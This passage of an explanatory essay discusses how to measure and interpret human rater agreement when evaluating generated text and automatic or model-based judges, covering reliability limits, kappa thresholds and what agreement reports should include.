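If a metric has a correlation of 0.5 with a single rater whose reliability is 0.4, its correlation with true quality would be about 0.5/√0.4, or 0.79. Unequal reliability can also make a metric seem better at judging one quality than another. Suppose a metric's correlation with true quality is 0.8 for both factual consistency and readability, but a single rater's reliability is 0.4 for consistency and 0.7 for readability. The measured correlations will be 0.51 and 0.67, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the metric is worse at judging consistency.

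Noise in human ratings does not always explain why a metric correlates weakly with them. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compared a model's scores with people's ratings of how safe places looked in images. The reliability of a single rating was only 0.14. The model's scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.26, and correcting for the noise raised the correlation only to 0.36.

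These calculations assume that errors are equally large on every item, but raters will probably disagree more about an ambiguous summary than about an obviously faithful one. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the limit without that assumption and demonstrates the method on ratings of speech quality.

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) showed that roughly the same limit applies to quadratic kappa if the metric's scores have the same mean and spread as the human scores. That condition matters when reliability is low. If a metric gave the exact true quality, its scores would vary less than a single rater's, so its kappa with that rater would be 0.8/1.4, or 0.57. Stretching its scores to match the rater's spread would raise kappa to 0.63 but make them less accurate.

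### The dispute over thresholds

Many researchers follow Krippendorff's 1980 textbook, which called agreement of at least 0.8 good, allowed tentative conclusions from 0.67 to 0.8, and advised discarding data below 0.67. He later described even 0.8 as "a pretty low standard". Most published evaluations of generated text would not meet this standard. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) surveyed 135 papers from 2008 to 2018. Only 24 reported agreement, and the average was 0.62 for Krippendorff's alpha and 0.40 for Cohen's kappa.

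The same three researchers had already argued that the standard does not suit judgements about language. For *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018), they repeatedly revised their guidelines for rating questions about a paragraph, most of them written by people. In the final round, agreement among seven raters was still below 0.67 on every criterion, and as low as 0.11 on one. Raters who knew the television series *Doctor Who* understood a scrambled question about Time Lords that the others found incomprehensible. Amidei and colleagues consider such variation a natural part of language, and warn that guidelines which suppress it could reward unnatural text. They suggest setting an expected range of agreement for each task and treating a value above it as a sign that the instructions may have been too restrictive.

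A 2019 paper recommends reporting a correlation alongside agreement, to show whether raters who give different scores still follow a consistent pattern. In one example, three experts scored 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss's kappa was 0.52, but Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a measure of how often raters put pairs of items in the same order, was 0.98. The experts disagreed mostly because some were consistently stricter than others.

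Much of this contrast comes from the two coefficients. Fleiss's kappa, as used here, gives no credit for near misses. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.87 for 300 items from what appear to be the same expert ratings. If so, the data would pass Krippendorff's threshold with a coefficient suited to ordered scores. Gamma, on the other hand, tends to be very high because it ignores ties. If rater A faults one of ten summaries and rater B faults that one and two others, gamma is 1, but the Pearson correlation is 0.51 and kappa is 0.41.

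Krippendorff objects to correlation because it shows whether one rater's scores predict another's, but not whether the two raters gave the same scores. This difference matters most when a summary must reach a fixed score to count as acceptable.

A more basic objection is that unexplained disagreement leaves the measured quality undefined. Omar and colleagues treat consistent agreement above chance as evidence that a task is well defined. Without such agreement, an average score may have no clear meaning. If half the raters penalize omissions and half ignore them, the average "consistency" score mixes accuracy and completeness in proportions that depend on who the raters were. A new group of raters might rank the models differently, and readers could not tell from a correlation what either group had measured.

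The argument for legitimate variation is stronger for readability than for factual consistency. People differ in what they find easy to read, and researchers can report results separately for different groups of readers. Whether an article gives a reopening date, for example, doesn't depend on taste. Some of the disagreements that Amidei and colleagues call ineliminable are oversights. Several of their raters missed that a question had changed the Palace of the Four Winds to the "Palace of Four Windows". Some sentences have two reasonable readings, but researchers should identify them before attributing low agreement to the variety of language.

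No single kappa threshold can settle whether data are good enough, partly because averaging ratings makes them more reliable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean rating from 36 raters with a kappa of 0.1 has a reliability of 0.8. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether the usual cutoffs should apply to averaged scores. A low kappa may be acceptable for ranking models if there are many items and raters. For labels on single summaries, the reliability of each published label matters, and averaging cannot fix a definition that raters interpret differently.

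### Human agreement as a benchmark for automatic judges

An automatic judge can agree with each of two human raters better than they agree with each other, if it makes fewer errors than they do. With a reliability of 0.4, two people have a kappa of about 0.4, while the limit for an automatic judge is 0.63. Researchers have nonetheless often treated agreement between people as the upper limit for an automatic system, and *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) made this its main hypothesis.

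Uto found such cases in essay scoring. On a set of essays by English learners, the average quadratic kappa between two human raters was 0.50. Against the mean of the two raters, a model with one rater's level of error would score 0.58 and a perfect model 0.82. A fairly standard model scored 0.54 and a stronger one 0.69, though with a different split of the data. Both exceeded the 0.50 between human raters, but only the stronger model exceeded the 0.58 expected of a typical human rater against the same target.

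A fair comparison between a judge and people must use the same target for both. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge's scores for the structure of proposed laws had a quadratic kappa of 0.84 with labels combined from five experts. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.90, but this range isn't directly comparable with the judge's kappa because the combined labels contain less noise than one expert's. If the experts' average kappa was 0.82, the middle of the range, and combining their labels worked like averaging, a typical expert would reach about 0.89 against an independent panel of five, compared with the judge's 0.84. The judge's exact agreement with the combined labels was only 67%, although nearly all the differences were one point.

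*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with three people who checked 1,994 answers against reference answers, a task close to rating factual consistency. The average kappa between people was 0.801, and the highest between a model and those people was 0.813. Han and colleagues call four models "super-consistent" because they scored more than one standard deviation above the human average. That standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, so the label is weakly supported. They were right to require more than a high correlation, because correlation doesn't measure whether a model grades more strictly than people do.

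Omar and colleagues test replacement more directly. For each item, they draw three human scores, replace one with a model's score, and recalculate agreement. A model passes if they can be confident that the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 49 of those the replacement raised agreement. On SummEval, replacing a human score with Gemini-3.1 Pro's raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65. On a dataset about loneliness, alpha was 0.90 among humans and at most 0.61 with any model as a replacement.

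This test is nearly meaningless when human agreement is low. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The test worked well on an image dataset with known correct labels, passing eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

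High agreement among model judges does not show that their ratings are accurate, because models may share errors. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, alpha was 0.79 to 0.84 between pairs of model judges and 0.67 to 0.72 between pairs of people. If everyone had measured the same quality with independent errors, alpha between a model judge and a person would be about 0.75. For one of the human raters, it was only 0.59 to 0.69. The model judges probably had something in common that the people did not, or the reverse.

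When an evaluation treats the original human labels as correct, a judge also loses agreement for each real error it finds in a summary that people labelled consistent. Researchers need to check a sample of the disagreements against the source before they call a judge better or worse than people.

### What a report should contain

Readers can interpret an agreement figure only if they know how the researchers obtained it. In their 2019 survey, Amidei and colleagues found that papers rarely gave the number of items or said whether raters had worked independently, and that nine of the 24 with an agreement figure used an unsuitable coefficient. The table shows what a report could contain for the first ten library summaries, with invented details for the raters and the rules:

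| What to report | Example for factual consistency |
|---|---|
| Definition | The article must support every statement; omissions do not count |
| Raters | Two students, trained on 20 other summaries; nobody was screened out |
| Independence | Both worked alone; kappa uses their scores from before any discussion |
| Items | Ten summaries by one model, each of a different article |
| Score distributions, from 1 to 5 | A: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2; B: 2, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
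| Exact agreement | Six of ten; the other four differ by one point |
| Coefficient and weights | Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights, chosen in advance |
| Value and 95% interval | 0.89, from 0.77 to 1.00 (jackknife, cut off at 1) |

Readability needs its own entries. For the ten summaries with a restricted range, exact agreement is also 60%, but quadratic kappa is 0.09, with a jackknife interval from −0.63 to 0.81. Ten nearly identical summaries were too few to show whether the raters could judge readability, but without the interval and the score distributions, a reader might conclude that they could not.

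*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) follows several of these practices. It reports agreement on the labels as they were before a model helped review them, and it calculates intervals by resampling items. For one language, all three raters agreed on 84% of the items and Gwet's AC1 was 0.88, but Fleiss's kappa was 0.25, with an interval that included zero. Readers who saw only the kappa would think the raters agreed much less than the other two figures indicate.

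A study that uses averaged scores should also report the reliability of the average and the number of raters. The most useful addition is a file with every rater's original score for every item, so that other researchers can calculate any coefficient they prefer.
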